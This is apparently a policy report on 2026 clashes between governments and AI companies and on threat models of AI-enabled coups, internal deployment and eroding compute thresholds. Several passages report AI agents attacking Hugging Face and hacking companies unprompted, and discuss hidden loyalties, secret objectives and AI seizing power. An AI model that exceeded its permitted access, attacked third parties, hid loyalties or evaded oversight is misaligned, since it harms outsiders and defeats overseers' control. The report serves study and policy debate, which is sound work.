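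In October the legal publication Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice. No American law requires a licence to sell an AI model, but developers now know that the government can force a model off the market after release, so a careful company will seek approval first, even if the process is officially voluntary. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached a similar conclusion in June, calling the order a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime".

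An ordinary licensing system has published criteria, and companies can usually appeal a refusal. The administration reportedly completed its framework in early August, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release its details.

*Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Politico report that executives at frontier companies considered this case-by-case oversight more damaging than anything the Biden administration had proposed. Parts of their industry had donated heavily to Trump because he promised to leave AI alone. The lack of published rules helps explain the executives' complaint. With written rules, a company knows what to prepare and when it can release a product, and its rivals face the same requirements.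 Without them, a company that has spent billions of dollars on a model may learn only at the end that it cannot sell it.

Executives also have an interest in describing any restriction as harmful, and asking for clear rules is different from asking for strict ones. But some people who want more regulation made the same complaint. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the withdrawal "an arbitrary, post-hoc system" and noted that Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases.

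### The FTC inquiry and California's lawsuit

Governments can also apply general laws to AI companies. In mid-October the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, CBS News reported. The agency reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

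The inquiry relies on the agency's long-standing power over unfair or deceptive practices, so it does not require a law specific to AI. For example, if a company told customers that its model was secure while hiding serious failures, the agency could treat the statement as deceptive. Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models. A subpoena gives the government access to records that the companies control, but it does not show that either company broke the law.

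California went further and sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state argues that the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. OpenAI had called the incident a "warning shot". A lawsuit is slower than an export order but harder to use arbitrarily, because the state must support its claim with evidence and OpenAI can answer in public. The suit is also an example of the state enforcement that Teachout wanted to preserve, since California did not need the federal government's permission to act.

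### The cryptography dispute

In early December, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and protects government communications, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. Any further work would be limited to a small team that coordinated with the agency. The NSA had made the request weeks earlier, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026).

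The agency was concerned that AI had progressed faster than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. According to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), an Axios report, the companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. VandeHei also reports that Google had told the government of similar but more limited progress, and that it was unclear whether every company had paused.

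On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said they had promptly told the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose. According to the statement, the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers. The companies had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods.

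They did not announce a pause, and they defended the research by citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate work will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. But the White House promoted the statement, so this was hardly open defiance. Three days later, the NSA denied that it was slowing AI, according to Barrett's *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (2026).

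The companies had the more unusual form of control because they knew about the weaknesses before the government did and could have published them. The NSA could offer expertise and had influence over future releases. Neither side has published the request, so outsiders cannot tell whether it was friendly advice or an instruction that the companies felt unable to refuse.

### Who prevailed, and why

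| Case | What the government wanted | What the company controlled | Who gave way | What decided it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starlink | Coverage near Crimea | A satellite network with no substitute | Ukraine | Control of the network |
| Ant and Alibaba | Less risky lending and more control over the companies | Payments, credit and online retail | The companies | Permission to sell shares and lend |
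| Anthropic and the Pentagon | Claude for all lawful uses | Terms of use and training of new versions | Neither on the terms; Anthropic lost the department's business | Power to choose suppliers, partly limited by a court |
| Anthropic's withdrawn models | No foreign access | The models' release | Anthropic | Export controls |
| GPT-5.6 | A limited first release | The model's release | OpenAI | Government pressure |
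| FTC and California | Records, and liability for harm | Internal documents and safeguards | Not yet decided | Consumer protection law and the courts |
| Cryptography | A pause in research | Unpublished findings | Unclear | Unclear |

These cases count against the claim that large technology companies are beyond state control. The only clear corporate victory came against a foreign government that was fighting for survival and had no alternative supplier. When their own governments issued binding orders, the companies obeyed or went to court. Anthropic won an important ruling, but it came from a federal judge, whose decision government agencies had to follow. The conflicts also do not fit the complete fusion of companies and states that Bremmer described in 2025.

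The companies still had some power to refuse. The Pentagon excluded Anthropic but never used the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Competition was part of the reason, as Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers. If Claude had been the only suitable model, Anthropic would have had more bargaining power, but the government would also have had more reason to compel it.

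### Power without published rules

Much of the American government's success came from officials deciding case by case instead of applying a published rule, which Axios' *AI+ Government* calls a "shadow AI policy". Speed is a good reason to work this way. If a model could help criminals break into hospitals, the government cannot wait two years for Congress to write a law. Secrecy can also be justified, since publishing the details of a request about encryption might show attackers where to look.

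Discretion also makes it easier to favour allies. Hours after the Pentagon cut ties with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the military. In a leaked memo, Amodei told staff that the government disfavoured Anthropic partly because it had not supported Trump. He was an interested party, and OpenAI may have offered terms the Pentagon preferred. The restrictions on GPT-5.6 show that good relations did not protect OpenAI from intervention. But without published criteria, nobody outside the government can check whether it treated similar models alike, and even a fair official would have trouble proving that it did.

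Favouritism can occur without an explicit deal. Henderson warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the secretary's demands and risking a designation. A company in that position may avoid criticising the government publicly to protect its contracts, and may be more willing to sign a voluntary promise such as the Joint Commitment when the president asks.

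Informal pressure can also escape court review. Anthropic could challenge its designation because the government had issued formal orders and had to give its reasons. OpenAI would have found it harder to sue over GPT-5.6 because it had agreed to limit the release. Export controls are formal, but the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts decisions under it from the usual court review of agency actions. A company can still raise constitutional claims, though these are generally harder to win than an argument that an agency ignored the evidence.

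### Conflicts the public never sees

Reporters cover ultimatums and lawsuits but seldom write about companies that change a product after a private request from officials. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and that the encryption discussions stayed secret for months. If that is right, the public record leaves out some of the government's easiest victories. It may also leave out cases in which officials dropped a demand because a company objected in private, as Lindblom's theory of business power would predict.

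Counting wins and losses in the known cases would be a poor way to judge who usually prevails, because companies and governments settle privately when both can guess the result. The disputes that become public are often those in which one side misjudged the other or wanted public attention. Lin concluded that the government had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic. If the company had accepted the Pentagon's terms in January, there would have been no court record, and few people outside the two organisations would have known that it had objected.

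## Threat models: from avoiding rules to seizing power

In the conflicts so far, companies have obeyed binding orders from their own governments or challenged them in court. Some researchers fear that much more capable AI could let a small group take over a government. No such takeover has happened, so these researchers rely on threat models.

A threat model is a structured account of how a harm could happen. Security engineers use one to list who might attack a system, what the attacker wants, which steps the attack requires and what could stop each step. A bank that models a dishonest manager may discover that she can open the vault with only her own key. That is worth fixing even if no manager has ever tried it, but the bank can't use the model to estimate how many managers are dishonest. Threat models can also mislead, because each added detail, such as the use of drones in a coup, makes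 a scenario more vivid but less probable.

### Why rulers need other people

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, starts from the point that rulers have long had to rely on other people's cooperation. Even a dictator needs soldiers to follow orders, civil servants to carry out policies and workers to produce wealth, and has to keep enough of them willing because any of them can refuse. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but few took place in mature democracies, because soldiers there stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same.

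AI could remove this limit in five steps:

1. AI surpasses the best human experts in fields that matter for seizing power, such as weapons research, strategy, persuasion and hacking.
2. Companies run enormous numbers of copies. If each copy needed about as much computation as a human brain, a company could probably afford millions or billions of them by 2030.
3. AI systems and robots replace many soldiers, officials and workers.
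4. Whoever controls these systems no longer needs the consent of the people they replaced.
5. A small group uses them to take power, and strikes or civil disobedience no longer threaten its rule.

Forethought said in April 2025 that this would require AI far beyond the systems of the time. AI has improved quickly since then, but the third step also depends on capable robots and on governments deciding to deploy them.

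### The three risk factors

One risk factor is AI that is loyal to an institution's leaders. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an AI company builds a system to replace its senior engineers. Some staff want it to refuse unethical instructions, but managers argue that this would reduce productivity, so it refuses only illegal ones. In another, a head of state insists that military AI must obey the commander-in-chief, and nobody settles what it should do if his order is illegal. Such loyalty is hard to prevent because leaders do have legitimate authority. In a constitutional crisis, even a well-designed system might be unable to determine whose orders were lawful.

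AI could also have hidden loyalties, appearing to serve an institution while secretly serving one person or group. For this to happen, the developer's checks and any outside audits would have to miss the problem.

The remaining risk factor is exclusive access to powerful capabilities. Rising costs could reduce the number of companies at the frontier, and a company whose AI did most of its research might pull far ahead of the others. Access could also narrow within a company. The company might keep a dangerous model from most of its staff while its chief executive demanded full access. If AI replaced the researchers, fewer people would need access.

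Forethought takes the risk that heads of state or military officials could seize power as seriously as the risk from company leaders. A techno-sovereign actor might therefore be the plotter, a supplier or a victim.

### Which steps require escaping oversight

Some of these steps are legal today, while others would require someone to evade, weaken or remove a safeguard first.

| Step | What would have to be missing or fail first |
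|---|---|
| Train a more capable model | Nothing, though some developers must assess its risks |
| Use it internally and restrict access to a few people | Very little, because few rules limit this |
| Make a company's AI workers obey its chief executive | Objections from the board and staff |
| Give one leader personal control of military AI | Procurement rules, the legislature and the courts |
| Build a private military force | Weapons laws and government inspection |
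| Take power | Resistance from soldiers, police and rival leaders |

A company could therefore get through the early steps without breaking any rule. At that stage, lobbying matters mainly because it can prevent laws that would let outsiders see what the company is doing. A head of state can also use legal powers to weaken the bodies that are supposed to restrain him.

### Stronger models inside companies

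Internal deployment means a developer uses an AI system inside its own organisation. OpenAI used GPT-4 this way for six months before releasing it in 2023. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, quotes a METR estimate that the best internal models in early 2026 were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones.

Many safety rules take effect when a company sells or releases a product. This works for products such as toasters, which pose little risk before customers use them. But an AI model can write code, run experiments and help train its successor long before any customer uses it. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) point out that internal versions often have fewer safeguards and more access to company systems. Some are "helpful-only" models, which developers train to comply with any request.

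Unreleased models have already harmed outsiders. According to Andrš, a research model that OpenAI used only internally had the broadest confirmed role in the July attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face was the first to disclose the attack publicly, and OpenAI disclosed its models' part days later. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* that Anthropic models in internal testing had also hacked companies.

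Research on the subject has grown since *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) warned that governance of internal deployment appeared to be absent. The concern was that AI could speed up AI research through better software alone, so a company might gain a large lead without building the data centres that would normally alert outsiders. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) cites one sign of such a speed-up, an average fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported from its Mythos Preview model. But employees' estimates of their own productivity can be wrong, and a fourfold gain for individuals does not make the company's research four times as fast.

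*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports that, of the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer about what companies would do with models capable of AI research, half expected companies to keep them internal and four expected a public release. A company might keep a model internal to protect its lead, or because the model is dangerous. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) reported that employees at both companies thought some models were too unsafe to release. Withholding such a model protects the public from people who would misuse it, but it also gives the company's leaders an ability that nobody else has.

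### What the law requires for internal models

California's 2025 law, SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act both cover internal use by large frontier developers. Kwon and Casper compared the two laws in January 2026:

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Must cover catastrophic risk from internal use | Same |
| Reports on that risk | Confidential summary every quarter | Same |
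| Serious safety incidents | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours |
| Incidents posing an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Report within 24 hours | Same |
| Registration of developers | None | Renewed every two years |
| Whistleblower protection | For staff who handle safety risks | None in the act |

Illinois has since become the third state with a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). No federal law sets comparable duties. A federal bill introduced in 2025 would let officials request a developer's code and model weights, but its ban on non-compliant deployment would apply only once a system left the company.

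Both state laws require a developer to review its risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines "extensively". Officials receive summaries without the underlying test results, and neither law provides an independent way to check the summaries. Internal models can also change between reports. A company might assess a model in January and then train it on new data every day in February. Because the company decides which changes are large enough to disclose, many small ones could add up to a much stronger model without triggering a new disclosure.

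Regulators also can't ask about a model unless they know it exists. New York's register identifies the developers but not the models they use internally.

It is unclear whether the EU AI Act covers internal models. The Act applies to AI systems that a company puts into service "for own use", and a recital treats a general-purpose model as placed on the market once its provider builds it into such a system. Pistillo finds this the more persuasive argument for coverage. The law firm Weil, in *Are you a GPAI model provider*, advises clients that the Act generally does not apply to a model they use only internally, unless it affects people's rights or is essential to something they sell or provide to others. The dispute may therefore depend on whether a model that helps to build the next commercial model is "essential" to that product, which no court has decided. The research exemption probably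 wouldn't cover such a model, because it is limited to systems built solely for scientific research.

Outsiders know more than they did in 2025, mainly because companies gave them access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. But METR also thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. METR was free to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything from the review.

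### Fifteen ways to lose the ability to restrain AI

The coup scenario is about who controls AI. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks whether governments could still restrain AI development if they decided they had to. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for an international halt to the development of superintelligent AI.

He starts with a possible system of restraint in which governments would ban training above a compute threshold, gather AI chips into monitored data centres, restrict research that weakened the threshold, and verify that other countries were doing the same. He then identifies fifteen developments that could make this system much harder or impossible, and rates how reversible each is.

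| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chips | Monitoring that states cannot trust |
| Training thresholds | Continued algorithmic progress; new AI methods and heavier use of computing after training | Training spread across many sites; failed research restrictions | |
| Dangerous models | Developing one; releasing one; releasing AI that can operate and spread without humans | | |
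| Politics | | Dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical change | AI company influence; states refusing verification; weak enforcement |

In Barnett's judgement, five of these are almost impossible to reverse, six are difficult to reverse and four are reversible. His reasoning is clearest for models and methods. Governments cannot make researchers forget a published technique. A developer cannot prove that it has deleted every copy of a model, because training involves making many copies and the weights of even the largest open models take up only about a terabyte. A developer may also need 10,000 to 100,000 processors to train a model but only a few to run it. Barnett therefore wants governments to act before anyone trains a dangerous model.

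Barnett considers company influence reversible, which fits the evidence from elections and court cases. Voters can replace politicians, and a later government can pass a law that an earlier one dropped. But the effects of that influence can be permanent. If lobbying delays a rule by three years, the next government can still pass it but cannot undo the technical progress made in the meantime. Barnett also expects company influence and society's dependence on AI to reinforce each other. Companies with more influence can encourage people to rely on their products, and people who rely on them are more likely to oppose restrictions.

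He does not know where the points of no return are, and he argues that this is a reason to act early. But the same uncertainty makes it hard to show that any particular year is the last chance.

### How efficiency gains erode compute thresholds

A compute threshold is useful only while dangerous abilities require a lot of computation. Better algorithms reduce how much a developer needs to reach a given level of ability. Barnett cites estimates that the amount falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If a certain ability now takes *C* operations of training and the requirement falls by a factor of *k* each year, then after *t* years it takes:

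*C* / *k*<sup>*t*</sup>

It drops below a fixed threshold *T* after this many years:

*t* = log(*C*/*T*) / log(*k*)

Suppose an ability requires 10<sup>26</sup> operations today, ten times the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>. If efficiency triples every year, a model with that ability will fall below the threshold in about two years.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time until an ability needing 10 times the threshold falls below it | Same, for 1,000 times the threshold |
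|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 6.3 years |
| 9-fold | 1 year | 3.1 years |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 20 months |

The middle row comes from Stix and colleagues' hypothetical case in which internal AI researchers raise the yearly gain from threefold to ninefold. The company would then make a year's worth of progress in six months, because 9<sup>0.5</sup> = 3. Internal deployment could therefore weaken a threshold faster than regulators expected when they set it.

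A regulator can keep lowering the threshold, but it will then cover more harmless models and smaller developers, and the regulator might eventually have to monitor ordinary computers. As the threshold erodes, the first to escape it are smaller developers that can reproduce last year's abilities with less computation. The leading companies' newest models are likely to stay above it because these companies train with more computation each year, so the threshold can still constrain them after it has stopped containing the abilities they pioneered.

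### Losing bargaining power without a coup

In slower threat models, people can lose power without anyone plotting to seize it or breaking the law. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and fight. If AI reduces that need, people may lose influence even if each decision to replace them seemed sensible at the time. A company that refused to automate would lose business to cheaper rivals, and a government that refused might fall behind other countries.

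*The Intelligence Curse* (2025), by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, compares this to the "resource curse". A government that lives on oil money needs little from its citizens, so it has less reason to educate or listen to them. Forethought lists the same mechanism as a background risk, because a government that taxed AI companies instead of workers could become less accountable and easier to overthrow.

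Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on workers. If half of them go on strike, it loses 40% of its revenue for as long as the strike lasts. If AI reduces the workers' share to 10%, the same strike costs the government only 5%. Bargaining power shifts to the companies that now pay most of the tax, because they can threaten to invest elsewhere. Business would still have what Lindblom called its privileged position, but workers would be much less able to counterbalance it.

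The comparison with oil has limits. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, and it remained one. In a 2011 study, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and did not find that relying on resources generally made them more authoritarian, though other political scientists dispute this. Citizens also keep their votes when they stop paying most of the taxes, so the danger is greatest where elections are already weak.

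Coups and gradual loss of power would leave different evidence. Someone investigating a coup would look for secret capabilities and unusual control over weapons. The slower process would appear in public statistics, such as workers' share of national income and the share of tax revenue that comes from a few companies.

### From lobbying to a seizure of power

The full chain from ordinary lobbying to a company-led coup has seven links:

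| Link | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Companies lobby and spend money against binding rules | Observed | Disclosure records and lobbying papers |
| 2. Rules become weaker or later as a result | Partly observed | Rules changed, but the companies' effect is disputed |
| 3. Companies use stronger models internally with little outside scrutiny | Observed | GPT-4 and the Hugging Face attack |
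| 4. AI does most AI research, and one company gains a large, lasting lead | First half partly observed | AI agents do significant engineering work at AI companies |
| 5. A few people have exclusive access to decisive capabilities | Not observed | Companies restrict some models and findings |
| 6. Governments and armies depend on AI that those people control | Not observed | Militaries use AI but still rely on people |
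| 7. Those people seize power | Not observed | Scenarios only |

METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) is the source for the engineering work in the fourth link. For the fifth link, the cryptography findings of Anthropic and OpenAI are a mild example of exclusive access, though the companies told the government about them, which a plotter would not do.

Evidence for the early links is only weak evidence for the late ones. Tobacco and oil companies have lobbied for decades without trying to overthrow a government, so we would expect AI companies to lobby whether or not a coup would follow.

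Small differences in judgement about the last four links also produce very different overall probabilities. If each has a 30% chance of happening once the previous one has, the chance of all four is 0.3<sup>4</sup>, or less than 1%. If each has a 60% chance, it is about 13%. These figures are invented, and nobody has data to choose between them. They also leave out other routes, such as that of a head of state, who could skip the lobbying and start with legal authority over an army.

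### Would rivals, soldiers or AI stop a coup?

Rival companies and armed forces would have strong reasons to resist a company's attempt to seize power, and a government could cut off the company's electricity or chips. If several companies have similar models, a company that attacked the government would also face AI working against it. Forethought accepts that widely shared capabilities would make a takeover hard.

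It responds that both protections could weaken. A company whose AI improved itself might gain a lead that its rivals could not close, and human soldiers cannot refuse an order that goes only to machines. A plotter would not need to defeat the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces did not intervene. The objection is convincing while people still do most of the fighting and no company has a decisive lead, so those are the conditions to watch.

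AI might also refuse to help. Companies already train their public models to reject many harmful requests and could train them to reject orders to overthrow a government. But whoever controls the training decides what a model refuses, and companies keep less restricted versions for internal use. Refusal therefore protects the public best when a company's leaders cannot remove it on their own.

A more alarming possibility is that AI takes power itself. Stix and colleagues describe a system that gains resources while pursuing a goal its developers did not intend. Forethought thinks a human coup could succeed briefly before the AI behind it turned on the coup's leaders. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to, so a person planning to replace an army with AI would have reason to doubt that it would obey. The risk of losing control should deter a careful plotter, though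 an overconfident one might go ahead anyway.

### When central control creates the danger

Governments may respond to these threats by centralising AI development. A single national project could protect its models from theft and end the race between companies. But it would also remove the rivals that might stop a coup, and put a few officials in control of the strongest AI. Forethought illustrates this with a fictional government project whose director gradually replaces his researchers with AI that answers only to him, then takes over the state. Forethought advises against centralisation unless it is necessary to reduce other risks.

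Barnett, by contrast, proposes concentrating chips in a few large data centres and having small buyers rent computing power instead of owning chips, because governments can track a few sites more easily than thousands. This would make AI easier to restrain, but it would also give more power to the companies that own the data centres and the governments that supervise them.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, since inspectors from several countries could watch the same data centres while separate companies trained models in them. But if one president or chief executive alone could switch the machines off, a system built to restrain AI would give that person control over everyone else's AI.

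## Proposed remedies and the evidence behind them

Each route around AI governance calls for a different remedy. Lawmakers can tighten definitions that companies might exploit, replace pledges with inspections, expose hidden money, divide control over the most capable systems, and track chips in case they want stricter limits later. Each remedy gives someone new authority or new rules to write, which companies or officials may try to use for their own ends.

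### Closing gaps in the EU AI Act

Yew and colleagues recommend a remedy for each type of avoision they describe. They want lawmakers to state that the Act still covers an AI product when a company adds a human reviewer or ordinary software to it. They would attach conditions to the exemptions, for example through a technical standard that specifies what a developer must publish before its model counts as open source. To stop companies from choosing a convenient category, they suggest independent risk assessments, an agreed way to count computation when training runs on many devices, and guidance on which benchmarks are meaningful.

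Technical standards suit this work because experts can revise them without a new law, and a company that follows them is presumed to comply with the Act. But they take a long time to write, as the postponement of the high-risk rules showed, and companies help to write them. In 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory reported that more than half of the members it could identify on the European committee responsible for AI standards worked for companies or consultancies.

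Independent assessments would stop companies from evaluating themselves, but would raise compliance costs. The Act's drafters limited such assessments at first because few certifiers had enough experience with AI.

A clearer definition can also create a new loophole. A customer that wants to avoid becoming a provider might steer a high-risk system with prompts instead of retraining it, get much the same result, and argue that it had made no substantial modification. Lawmakers could define a modification by its effect, but then customers would not know their duties until they had tested the result. Yew and colleagues mention a more drastic remedy, a law that covers all software, but they doubt that the public would support it.

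### Three bills before Congress

In the United States, the main proposals would give the government oversight powers that voluntary pledges do not provide. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that were before Congress in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

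| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Before release | No binding federal safety standards, but the government can block a model | The government must approve each advanced model | Models must meet federal standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block them |
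| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside companies |

The SAFE AI Act is the strongest of the three and the only one with a Republican sponsor, Maloy. Its evaluators would test models before a company used them internally, which would close much of the gap in current rules on internal deployment. The regulator could limit how fast a company's models improve and require human oversight of AI research. The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

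The proposal's main weakness is that most of its measures would start only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. At the rates of progress that Barnett cites, developers could by then reach a given level of ability with a fifth of the computation previously required, or possibly less than a four-hundredth.

The MONITOR Act would formalise the Trump administration's informal system of approvals. In September, Schiff had argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that the law should require every AI company to have independent monitors. The FRONTIER Act also relies on independent verifiers, but without binding federal standards it is less clear what a model has to achieve to pass. It would therefore fall short of what the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) requested,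 also in September, in a joint letter with Consumer Reports and other organisations, which asked the government to set enforceable standards and make independent audits compulsory.

The position on state law has changed quickly. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) thought the June draft that grew into the FRONTIER Act was the best federal framework yet proposed, but that it would do more harm than good because it overrode state laws. Keeping state laws in force creates more compliance work for developers but provides a second safeguard. For example, Illinois will soon require frontier developers to hire independent auditors.

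The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues, in discussing an earlier proposal, that a law requiring testing is only as strong as the agency that does the testing. It suggests that with only about five frontier companies, government testing could be faster and more independent than testing by a new private industry of assessors.

Suppose five companies each release six models a year, and a government agency's testing team needs six weeks to test one. Testing all thirty would take four teams. With two teams the agency could test about seventeen, and the law would have to specify whether the other thirteen must wait or can be released untested. If they must wait, companies will press for shorter tests. If they can be released, companies will benefit from keeping the agency understaffed.

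Companies can also weaken a remedy by drafting it themselves. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) says Anthropic's leaked draft bill would arguably have made it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. He also worries that passing a weak law could use up the political will for a stronger one. That is a real risk, but waiting for a perfect bill could leave the country with no law at all.

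### Inspectors in nuclear plants and banks

Placing government evaluators inside companies has precedents in other industries. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission began stationing resident inspectors at reactors in the late 1970s and expanded the programme after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Serious incidents at American reactors became much rarer over the following decades. But operators also improved training and equipment and founded an organisation to review one another's plants, so it is hard to say how much the inspectors contributed.

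Inspectors can also miss serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The resident inspectors had missed the damage. The NRC had also let the owner postpone a shutdown for inspection, and the agency's inspector general concluded that concern about the owner's costs had influenced the decision.

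The evidence from banking is better because supervision has sometimes changed for reasons unrelated to the banks. In 1983 a regulator of American savings and loan associations moved an office from Little Rock to Dallas, and most of its supervisory staff did not move. John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche found that the lenders under that office then took more risks and failed more often. Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser compared similar banks that received different amounts of attention because supervisors concentrate on the largest banks in each district. The more closely supervised banks made safer loans without growing more slowly or earning less.

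Supervisors still have to act on what they find. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings. The Federal Reserve's review concluded that its supervisors had seen problems but had not pushed the bank hard enough to fix them.

These studies support putting examiners inside AI companies, although the danger of a model is harder to measure than the risk of a loan. Examiners who work beside a company's staff for years may also adopt the company's views. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits this risk by moving resident inspectors after at most seven years at one site, and an AI regulator could do the same.

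### Limiting influence

Disclosure rules can make it harder for donors to hide behind nonprofits. In 2022 Arizona voters passed a law that requires groups spending heavily on campaign advertising to name the original source of the money, even if it passed through other organisations. A federal version would reveal who funded Public First Action. A similar rule for spending would reveal which firms did the work that Leading the Future paid for through two Delaware companies. Lobbying reports could also include more detail, such as whether the lobbyist supports or opposes a bill, which Colorado already requires.

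In an experiment published in 2015, Travis Ridout, Michael Franz and Erika Franklin Fowler found that attack ads from unfamiliar groups were less persuasive when viewers learned who the donors were. But disclosure can also expose donors to retaliation. Because of that risk to members, the Supreme Court ruled in 1958 that Alabama could not force the NAACP, a civil rights group, to hand over its membership list. A disclosure law also needs an enforcer, and the Federal Election Commission cannot enforce one when it lacks a quorum.

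Another remedy is to limit moves between government and industry. Former US senators must wait two years before lobbying Congress, and former House members one year, but both can advise lobbyists immediately.

Research on the revolving door is mixed. Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen found that lobbyists who had worked for a senator lost 24% of their revenue when that senator left office, which suggests that clients were paying for access. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that patent examiners approved more applications from firms that later hired them. But Ed deHaan and colleagues found that lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission who later joined private firms had generally been tougher in enforcement cases, perhaps to show their skill.

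A long waiting period would also make it harder for the government to recruit AI experts, because many of them expect to return to industry. If the government instead paid them more and kept them off cases involving a recent or likely future employer, it would lose less expertise than under a general ban.

Independent expertise lets officials question what companies tell them. Alexander Hertel-Fernandez found in a 2014 study that American state legislators with little time and few staff were more likely to use model bills from a business-backed group. This fits the concern that officials who lack expertise will rely on industry for it. Congress had its own technical advisers in the Office of Technology Assessment until it stopped funding the office in 1995. Governments can still build such expertise, as Britain did when it started its AI Security Institute with £100 million. A legislature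 can close an office that gives unwelcome advice, so secure funding matters as much as the original budget.

### Dividing control over advanced AI

Forethought proposes rules to stop AI from helping a small group seize power. Developers would train AI to obey the law and to refuse to help anyone bypass a company's security or plant secret loyalties in AI systems. The rules would prevent any one person from commanding enough military AI to stage a coup, and might require several senior officials to approve important orders. They would also bar government AI from serving a political party's interests.

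Inside companies, separate teams would control different stages of development, and several people would review the code. Developers would also record a digital fingerprint of each finished model, so auditors could later detect tampering. The safeguards would have to work against the chief executive as well as outsiders.

In an experiment that Forethought cites, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model with a hidden objective and asked teams to find it. Teams that could examine the training data succeeded, while a team that could only question the model from outside did not. This suggests that an audit without access to training data could give false reassurance. But the researchers had planted the objective as an exercise, and a company might hide a secret loyalty more skilfully.

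Forethought also recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers. Suppose each supplier has a 5% chance of secretly controlling its systems. A military that relies on one supplier runs a 5% risk. If it uses three independent suppliers, and a plot can succeed only if at least two of them are compromised, the risk is:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%

These figures are invented, and the benefit depends on the suppliers being independent. If all three built their systems with the same company's AI, one hidden flaw could affect them all.

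Buying from several suppliers can weaken another of Forethought's safeguards, the terms of service in contracts between AI companies and governments. Forethought finds these terms promising because a government cannot change them on its own. But the Pentagon, which had other suppliers available, responded to Anthropic's limits by excluding the company. Contract terms are a stronger check if every supplier insists on them or if a law sets them.

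Sharing access can stop a few people from monopolizing a powerful capability. Forethought proposes sharing strategic capabilities widely, giving cyber capabilities first to defenders of critical systems, and having several government bodies oversee military ones. Wider access makes coups harder but can make misuse and theft easier. The safeguards would slow research, and detailed logs could become evidence against a company in court, so companies have reasons to resist them.

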